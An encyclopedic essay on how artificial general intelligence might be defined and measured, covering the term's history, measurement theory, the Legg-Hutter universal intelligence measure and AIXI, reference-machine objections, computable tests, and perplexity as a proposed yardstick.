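# Formal and measurable criteria for artificial general intelligence

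## What a criterion for general intelligence has to settle

Most people who use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) would agree that it means a machine with broad intelligence, unlike a program that handles only a few kinds of task. They disagree about how broad and how good that intelligence has to be, and therefore about what would show that a particular machine has it. The question is now a practical one. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary from Huxiu, reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, welcomed reporters to the AGI era on September 3, 2026. It counts four incompatible definitions of AGI in current use.

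### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilize the balance between military powers. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. The first condition concerns the machinery, the second its abilities and the third the work it can do. Each calls for different evidence, because a machine could meet one without the others.

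Hardly anyone noticed the paper, and the term spread only after it was coined a second time. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities, under the working title "Real AI". That title was bound to annoy people working on narrow AI, because it implied that their AI was not real. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that after he emailed friends, Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Peter Voss, another early AGI researcher, told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the name together. Goertzel did not want "strong AI", partly because its opposite, "weak AI", was an odd name for a chess machine like Deep Blue, and partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have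 minds.

The term "artificial general intelligence" was meant to contrast with narrow AI. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) distinguishes the field from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term appealed to researchers who thought AI had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who also worked in AI at the time, took it as a pejorative for everyone else's work. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel recalls that researchers held a workshop in 2006 and began an annual conference in 2008. The term described what this community hoped to build, but it did not include a test for whether a machine had achieved it.

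### Definition, measure, criterion and test

Arguments about AGI often confuse four things: a definition, a measure, a criterion and a test. Temperature illustrates the difference. "How hot something is" is a definition and doesn't provide a number. The Celsius scale is a measure, a rule that assigns a number to each object. A criterion settles a yes-or-no question, and doctors get one by adding a threshold to the measure: a body temperature of 38 °C or more counts as a fever. A test is what someone does on a given occasion, such as putting a thermometer under a patient's tongue. If the patient has just drunk hot tea, the test gives a misleading result, but this doesn't affect the definition, measure or criterion.

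The same division applies to intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some 70 definitions and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A measure has to specify which environments count and how much weight each gets. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, gives simpler environments more weight. A criterion also needs a threshold, and a test needs a finite list of tasks. Some criteria don't use a number. One candidate in *What is AGI?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is whether a robot can walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee.

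An instrument can come before the definition of what it measures, as thermometers did for temperature. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) retells this story from a history by the philosopher Hasok Chang. In 1776 the best thermometers gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that matched at the freezing and boiling points could still differ in between, and finding out which liquid expanded evenly required a thermometer already known to be reliable. The nineteenth-century experimenter Henri Victor Regnault avoided this circularity by comparing instruments of the same kind with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. This showed that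 the mercury thermometers could not all be right, though it did not prove that the air thermometers were.

In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring took a shortcut by defining intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. Under this definition, the results of two tests can never conflict, because each test defines its own kind of intelligence, so Regnault's comparison no longer serves a purpose.

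An instrument can also rank things without measuring how far apart they are. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, separates thermoscopes, which show only that one body is hotter than another, from thermometers, which show by how much, and credits Joseph Black's work around 1760 with making the distinction possible. Most AI benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) look like thermoscopes. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly does better than one that answers 30%, but it isn't necessarily twice as intelligent. A ranking is enough for a criterion that only has to place systems above or below a threshold. But the claim that a company has come 80% of the way to AGI, which Huxiu attributes to OpenAI's Mark Chen, requires a scale that measures distance, and nobody has built one.

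### Breadth and level

A criterion for AGI has to set requirements for both level of performance and breadth, because a system can be strong in one and weak in the other. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any human being but can do almost nothing else, while a ten-year-old can attempt nearly any task but is mediocre by adult standards at nearly all of them.

A criterion for general intelligence also has to specify how to combine scores from different tasks, because the meaning of "general" doesn't determine whether to use the average or the lowest score. Suppose one system scores 100, 100 and 10 on three tasks and another scores 70 on all three, so that both average 70. If the criterion uses the average, excellent arithmetic can make up for very poor kitchen skills. Using the lowest score instead would disqualify a system for one weakness, even if it excels at everything else.

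Counting tasks is also difficult. A chess engine can handle an enormous number of positions it has never encountered, which could count as one task or many, depending on how one defines a task. Goertzel conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others. If so, breadth is a matter of degree, and measuring it requires first deciding which tasks to count and how much each one matters.

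### The agent and its environment

Many formal proposals treat the system under judgment as an agent, and everything that it receives observations from and acts on as its environment. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number that records how well it is doing at whatever goal someone has set. It takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns the next observation and reward. Write the history up to the agent's turn as

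$$h_t = o_1 r_1 a_1 \, o_2 r_2 a_2 \dots o_t r_t.$$

The agent is then a rule $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, which gives the probability of each action after each history. The environment is another rule, $\mu(o_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action. The agent's success in that environment is the expected value of its total reward, $r_1 + r_2 + \dots$ In chess, $o_t$ is the board, $a_t$ is a move, and the reward might be 1 for winning the game and 0 at every other step.

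Applying this picture to a real system requires some decisions. A language model normally gets no reward for answering a question, so whoever applies the picture has to supply a goal. They also have to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. During a test, a model usually runs inside a harness, the software that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. If the harness lets the model keep a file of notes, the file could count as part of the agent or part of its environment, and the agent may look much more capable if the file is counted as part of it.

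The policy $\pi$ specifies which actions follow which histories, but not how the system arrives at them, so two systems with the same $\pi$ are the same agent even if they work differently inside.

### Five reference cases

A criterion for general intelligence can be too broad or too narrow. Both mistakes are easier to spot if we test each criterion on the same five cases: a thermostat, a chess engine, a giant lookup table, a language model with fixed weights, and an adult human.

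A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. It pursues a goal of sorts and does its one job well. Nobody thinks it is an AGI, but it can meet a criterion that requires a system's internal state to follow the world but does not specify how much of the world it must follow.

Chess engines are a problem for any criterion that relies on a single impressive task. According to the MIRI post, Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor, and I. J. Good thought in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring ultraintelligent machines very close. Engines later beat the best human players but could do nothing else. Newell's group had allowed that there might be some trick that is to chess what the wheel is to the leg.

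The giant lookup table is an imaginary system that stores a good response to every possible history and only retrieves them. For conversations of 1,000 characters in a 30-symbol alphabet, it would need about $10^{1477}$ entries, while the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. The table still matters because any agent that acts deterministically over a limited number of steps has the same $\pi$ as some such table. If the agent meets a criterion based only on behavior, the table must meet it too. One can accept that result because nobody will ever build the table, or conclude that the criterion must also cover how a system produces its answers. Smaller versions of the table do exist, such as a program that has memorized the answer key to a test.

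A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned and stay fixed in ordinary use. The model can pick up a new rule during a conversation and apply it, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Huxiu describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra making up its own shorthand to work through an unfamiliar game and keeping none of it for the next task. A criterion that requires learning has to settle whether such temporary learning counts, and whether notes saved by the harness would change the answer.

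People are the usual example of general intelligence, yet ambitious criteria often exclude them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects even the example, and told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) sets the goal as a model capable of the full range of human problem solving, which no individual covers. The MIRI post considers a vocational exam for every job on a long list of economically important ones, and says it is doubtful that any single human could pass them all. It suggests that many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each. That would let some people qualify, but it changes the criterion to what a system could learn to do rather than what it can do today.

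Avoiding one kind of failure makes the other more likely. The obvious way to exclude the chess engine is to add tasks, but each added task makes it more likely that the criterion will exclude the human too.

### Whether a test measures what it claims to

Even a sound criterion needs a test, and the test may measure something else. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score is how often a model's short answer exactly matches the right one. The inference from that score to reasoning ability can fail for mundane reasons. For instance, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple,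 so a good score on it would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. These percentages are rough because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, and the sample stops at 2024. They still suggest that for many benchmarks, nobody had checked whether the score reflected the ability the benchmark was named for. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that researchers should first define a clear concept for a stated purpose, then design the instrument and validate it against that concept.

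One way to check what a test measures is to compare it with other tests. Its scores should agree with those from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and should not simply track scores from tests of a different one (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks, cites earlier work in which model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. A developer who uses such a benchmark to measure safety may be measuring general capability instead.

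Exams written for people may also be a poor guide to what a machine can do. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that the exam doesn't test, because those abilities tend to come together in people, but they may not in a machine. Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, quotes a group of AI scholars who warn against inferring expert mathematical reasoning from success at olympiad problems. They were right that the inference is weak, but its conclusion can still be true. Huxiu reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open mathematical problems, and published formal proofs that a computer can check. This result, which came from outside the test, is much better evidence of mathematical ability than any olympiad score.

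### Kinds of evidence

Proposed criteria for AGI differ most in the evidence they accept. Some rely on derivation, where one proves from a mathematical description of an agent how it would score, without running anything. Others rely on intervention, where an experimenter changes something in the world that a system learns from or acts in and looks for a corresponding change in the system. Some use controlled tests, where an examiner sets tasks meant to be new to the system and limits the help it can get. Others compare the system's scores with human scores on the same tasks. Finally, some rely on observed achievement, which is what a system has done without an examiner, such as doing a job, proving a theorem or making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

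## Expected reward over all environments: the Legg-Hutter measure

Universal intelligence is the best-known attempt to give general intelligence an exact mathematical definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, derived it from their informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The measure assigns a number to every possible agent, from one that acts at random to an ideal one that no computer could run. It doesn't set a threshold for AGI, so it isn't yet a criterion. Nobody can calculate the exact number for a real system, so most of what researchers know about the measure comes from proofs.

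### From the informal definition to a formula

The informal definition mentions goals, so a formal one must specify how an agent gets a goal. A tester can't assume that a machine understands instructions, so Legg and Hutter use reward, much as a dog trainer uses treats. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it. So chess with a reward for losing is a different environment from chess with a reward for winning.

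The next step is to turn a stream of rewards into one number. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. Another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step on average, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to 900. Which did better depends on how much later rewards count. A common solution is to shrink later rewards by a fixed rate, but then the choice of rate would affect every score. Legg and Hutter avoid this by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's success in environment $\mu$ is then its expected total reward,

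$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1.$$

Legg and Hutter interpret the "wide range of environments" as every computable environment. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each next observation and reward. Such an environment can still involve chance. No program can predict the flips of a fair coin, but a very short one can calculate that heads has a probability of one half. Without this restriction, most environments would have no finite description and little structure for an agent to learn. The restriction excludes little of practical interest, since no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense.

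There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits those four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. If simple environments carry more weight, an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average.

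To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string $x$:

$$K(x) = \min_{p}\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Here $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length, and $U$ is the reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a string recording a trillion coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string would reproduce it. The complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

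Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which is $2^{-K(\mu)}$. This is also the probability of hitting on that shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. The agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its successes:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $E$ is the set of all computable environments that respect the limit on reward. Since the weights add up to at most 1, so does the score.

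Legg and Hutter argued informally that their formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that records which action has given the best reward after each observation should score higher than one that acts at random, because many environments have some regularity that it can exploit. An agent that also remembers the previous step can learn to alternate between two actions, which the first agent cannot. One that plans two steps ahead will climb a playground slide for the reward of sliding down, even though staying at the bottom gives slightly more reward immediately. Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to establish which of two more complicated agents scores higher.

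### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It starts by giving each computable environment $\mu$ a probability of $2^{-K(\mu)}$ of being the one it is in. After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which lowers the probability of environments that fit the data poorly. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

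AIXI maximizes $\Upsilon$ almost by definition. A weighted sum of rewards over many environments equals the expected reward in a single mixture of them, and AIXI plans optimally for that mixture. Legg and Hutter obtained the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. So AIXI's perfect score is not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence. Better evidence is that AIXI provably learns to perform well in many kinds of problems, although Laurent Orseau showed that it does not approach optimal behavior in every computable environment.

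AIXI explicitly predicts how the world will respond to its actions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an ideal agent, AIQI, that instead directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action. The paper proves that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal performance, provided that its initial hypotheses include the truth.

### Changing the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is in. A task that takes one line in a language built for lists might take fifty in another, and nothing in the formula determines which reference machine to use. A small example shows what this can do. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits, and therefore weights of 0.25 and 0.03125. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, so its score is

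$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.03125 \times 0.1 \approx 0.228.$$

Agent B earns 0.5 in both. Another reference machine could make the first environment complex and the second simple, which would swap their weights.

| Agent | Reward in the two environments | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

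Neither agent has changed, but A goes from well ahead of B to well behind.

A standard theorem limits how much switching universal machines can change complexities, but the weights can still change by large factors. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first gets a translating program, so switching machines changes complexities by at most the translator's length. A thousand-bit translator hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a billion bits. The formula, however, uses $2^{-K}$, so a change of $c$ bits multiplies or divides a weight by $2^c$. In the example, each complexity changes by only three bits, but each weight changes by a factor of eight.

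Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the reversal in the table can become extreme if any universal machine is allowed. (A prior, here, is the set of weights that comes from a choice of machine.) Suppose an AIXI is built for one machine, and an environment gives no reward forever after that AIXI's first action, but full reward forever after any other first action. On some reference machine, this environment has such a short description that it gets 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001 on that machine, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

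They also kept the measure fixed and changed the machine on which AIXI bases its expectations. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no reward forever once it deviates. If AIXI's prior gives this environment enough probability, AIXI will follow the policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. It will never find out that deviating wouldn't end its rewards, because while it follows the policy it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In their example, a game gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic AIXI could keep following a policy that gets every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them right.

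An AIXI with the wrong prior can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Every computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" without a fixed reference machine.

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. A natural one might behave better, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller looked for a distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another, and proved that the one he wanted does not exist. Requiring short translators to and from some standard machine leaves open the choice of standard. It also wouldn't exclude much, since for a threshold of 0.001, about ten extra bits are enough to run the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one.

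Training before the test might help. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that very powerful agents will score well on any reference machine if they can first train on samples from it. An AIXI agent that had failed the rigged environment in training could start with a different action next time. Whether training would help an agent with a dogmatic prior is less clear, because such an agent avoids the actions that would correct its prior.

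The reference machine therefore has to be part of the definition, and anyone who reports a score should say which machine they used. Having to choose a machine weakens the claim that the measure is independent of human choices, but it doesn't make the measure useless. Unlike a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which never alters which of two bodies is hotter, a change of reference machine can reverse which of two agents scores higher.

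### Estimates that a computer can run

A second objection is that nobody can compute $\Upsilon$. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one that no program can significantly compress, although no one can check a sequence for every possible pattern. In practice they use statistical tests and accept that a sequence might pass them all and still have a pattern.

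That defends the definition, but a practical test still needs something computable. One solution is to count a program's running time as well as its length. Leonid Levin's complexity, $Kt$, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so a short program that runs for a billion years no longer counts as simple. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, a related set of weights.

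Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test along these lines that an examiner can stop at any time. It begins with simple, fast environments. They become more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly, so the same procedure can in principle suit an insect, a person or a very fast machine. The longer the test runs, the better its estimate. The rewards are balanced so that random actions earn zero on average, which prevents an agent from scoring well in environments that give rewards regardless of what it does.

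Legg and Veness's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) avoids complexity calculations. They generated environments by choosing program symbols at random in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. Short programs turn up more often, so the sampling itself gives them more weight, and the score is the agent's average reward. They discarded any program that used more than 1,000 computation steps in a turn.

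They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs each. In the longest trials, of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as expected, with random actions scoring zero, simple learning algorithms scoring higher, and a practical approximation of AIXI scoring highest. The AIXI approximation did worse in short trials because its more complex world model took longer to learn. The order was much the same when they changed details of the machine, such as the number of symbols its memory cells could hold.

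These results are some evidence that the choice of machine matters less in practice than Leike and Hutter's theorems suggest. But the agents were all small learning algorithms, and Legg and Veness tried only variants of one machine. Almost 40% of the randomly generated programs had ten symbols or fewer, and the shortest ones produced nothing interesting. AIQ shows that an approximation can rank simple learners, but not that a high score would predict success in an office or a laboratory.

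Two papers from October 2026 try to build better tests. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) objects that the formal definitions provide no concrete family of tasks with an explicit notion of difficulty. AIQ provides tasks, but it gives only the length of one program for each. That program may not be the shortest, and its length is a poor guide to difficulty. The paper instead uses worlds governed by combinations of rules, where difficulty depends on how many rules, and which ones, were left out of training.

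*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a language model as the reference machine, so a "program" is a phrase in ordinary language. For example, given the start of the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", the phrase "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" makes the model produce the rest. A phrase takes few bits to encode if the model assigns its words high probability, and many if it assigns them low probability. The total complexity is this number of bits plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that the model processes to reach its answer. To avoid disputed answers, the test keeps only sequences for which all the descriptions with the lowest total complexity give the same continuation.

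The examiner starts from the pattern and generates the sequence from it, so a weak model can set problems that much stronger ones cannot solve. Using a reference model with only 14 billion parameters, Hernández-Orallo tested twelve language models. Their success fell as complexity rose (rank correlation −0.79), and their ability scores correlated at 0.76 with an existing index of general AI capability. The test can certify problems up to about 190 bits beyond the reach of the strongest model.

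The test measures ability in bits, on a scale with a true zero. This makes it more like a thermometer than ordinary benchmarks are, but it measures only one kind of ability, and nobody has established what score would count as AGI. The examinee predicts sequences and never acts, so the test leaves out exploration, which Legg and Veness consider essential. Using a machine that treats culturally familiar patterns as simple also conflicts with one of Legg and Hutter's aims, to avoid favoring any species or culture.

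### Computing costs and the agent's place in the world

The formula also doesn't account for how much time and memory an agent uses. AIXI can consider every possible future before making its first move, because the environment doesn't change until it acts. Legg and Hutter argue that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone found a way around those limits, they say, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we wouldn't consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. Their measure does account for how efficiently an agent learns, since one that learns from fewer observations collects more reward. François Chollet's later measure makes that kind of efficiency central.

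Their defense works for comparing what agents achieve, but it leaves out part of how real agents achieve it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that an environment with a short description can still take enormous computation to predict. A real agent benefits from doing this computation once and keeping the result, whereas AIXI gains nothing from this because its computation is unlimited. Hutter also considered versions of AIXI with limits on program length and running time.

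A related objection is that the formula places the agent outside the world. The agent and environment exchange signals, but nothing in the environment can damage the agent, edit its memory or slow it down. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it cannot represent itself or another AIXI as part of its environment.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a measure called space-time embedded intelligence to correct this. The environment runs the agent's program as part of its own computation, so it can alter the agent and limit how fast it computes. In the most extreme version, the agent is just a set of bits initially placed in the environment's memory, and its score depends on what happens afterward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that this seems to capture every problem that arises from an agent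 being part of its world, but doubts that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. If the environment can rewrite the agent's bits, it is hard to say which later bits are still the agent.

The 2025 paper favors reflective AIXI, a version from MIRI that can consider environments containing agents as powerful as itself. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, but an algorithm can approximate it better and better over time, which no one has shown for the original AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to several agents that model one another. Its background section repeats the warning that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, so the choice of reference machine remains a problem even when the agent is part of its environment.

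### Environments that nobody meets

Most computable environments have nothing to do with the problems that people want machines to solve, and the weights can make this worse because they favor the shortest programs. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticizes the measure for giving very high weight to the simplest problems and for using complexity where it should use difficulty. A complex environment can still be easy, such as a world with intricate physics that gives full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter accept that complexity and difficulty differ. They weight by complexity on purpose, since they want to reward agents for preferring simple hypotheses about the world, including the parts that don't affect reward.

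Goertzel's alternative, pragmatic general intelligence, replaces the universal weights with ones that reflect where an agent will actually operate. In simplified form it is

$$\sum_{\mu,\, g} \nu(\mu)\, \gamma(g, \mu)\, V^{\pi}_{\mu, g},$$

where $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu,g}$ is how well the agent achieves the goal there. For a household robot, kitchens would get a large weight and random BF programs almost none. A second version also takes account of the computing resources the agent uses, which answers part of the previous objection.

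This makes the score more relevant, but it lets whoever chooses the weights largely determine which agents score highest. If chess got all the weight, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would count as one of the most intelligent agents possible. The universal weights avoid such deliberate choices, although the choice of reference machine is still somewhat arbitrary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Legg and Hutter, discusses a similar compromise, limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. A hard limit, however, would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. The report also mentions a softer option, choosing a reference machine that makes relevant environments simple.

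Other critics reject the reason for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Michael Timothy Bennett's alternative also drops the preference for short descriptions. If simplicity is only a convenient habit of thought, it is a poor basis for deciding which environments matter. Legg and Hutter's best evidence for preferring simplicity is that intelligence tests treat the simplest continuation as correct, but that shows what testers value rather than how the world works. Legg and Hutter still need unequal weights of some kind, and the usual no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to their measure because those theorems assume equal weights.

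*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) questions whether a single number makes sense. Adding up rewards assumes that success in one environment is comparable with success in another. In the two-environment example, a gain of 0.1 in the simpler environment outweighs a loss of 0.7 in the more complex one. Someone who considers navigation and conversation separate kinds of intelligence would see no reason to weigh one against the other in this way.

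### The reference cases and the missing threshold

A thermostat would score very low because it follows one rule, which earns much reward only in environments that reward that rule or reward everything. A chess engine succeeds at a much harder task, but chess is complex enough to have a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, below even their simple agent that records which actions earn reward. The measure therefore gives narrow systems low scores, as it should, at least on a reasonable reference machine.

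The giant lookup table scores exactly as well as the agent it copies, and Leike and Hutter use such a table in a proof. A finite table of AIXI's first actions can score arbitrarily close to AIXI if later rewards shrink quickly enough. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about what a system can do.

A language model with fixed weights scores higher if it learns within a conversation, because the policy $\pi$ can use the whole history. It scores lower if it forgets between conversations, unless the harness's notes count as part of the agent. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data. The fair comparison is therefore between AIXI and a model's architecture and training procedure together, judged over its whole lifetime. Comparing AIXI with a trained model would first require giving AIXI the same training data.

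Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score on their measure, and suggested that some learning algorithms might do better, since much of the human brain is specialized for human senses. Legg and Veness describe an experiment by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm in the same artificial environments. These environments had only three, six or nine states and largely random structure, which probably favored the algorithm. But the measure gives most of its weight to environments generated by short programs, and these are often abstract in the same way.

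This makes it difficult to turn universal intelligence into a criterion. The natural threshold for human-level AGI would be a typical adult's score, but nobody knows that score, and it would change with the reference machine. With some reference machines, a simple algorithm might reach the threshold. Genewein and colleagues use the measure only to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, and argue that they therefore don't need a precise threshold for their purposes. They use a different standard for AGI, which is roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

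## Formal measures without rewards: prediction, adaptation and indistinguishability

Universal intelligence scores every agent by the reward it collects, but many AI systems have no obvious reward. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) gives the example of programs that generate images or video, which also lack a clearly separate environment. Some formal proposals instead judge a system by how well it predicts, which tasks it can complete, or whether an observer can tell its output from something else.

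### Prediction and perplexity

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for useful behavior, such as solving science problems or writing working code. Perplexity measures how well a model has learned to predict the next token.

Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains the arithmetic behind it. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The surprisal of the token that actually comes next is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token that the model considered unlikely has a high surprisal. The average over $T$ tokens is the cross-entropy $H$, which researchers also call the loss, and perplexity is 2 to the power of $H$:

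$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{H}.$$

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to four successive tokens in a text. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, so the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for an average of 1.25 bits and a perplexity of about 2.4. A model that gave each of these tokens a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible.

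Greene explains that anyone who has the model can use it to compress the text to almost exactly its total surprisal in bits, and later recover every character. A model that predicts the text better can therefore compress it further. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the limit for any compressor, but a lab can easily compute a model's perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to use perplexity to compare the most advanced models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that a measure rooted in perplexity could provide "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Labs would agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other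 measurements until they could better understand and monitor their models.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity (another name for cross-entropy) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the later model. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. So the scale has no known point at which a model becomes generally intelligent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

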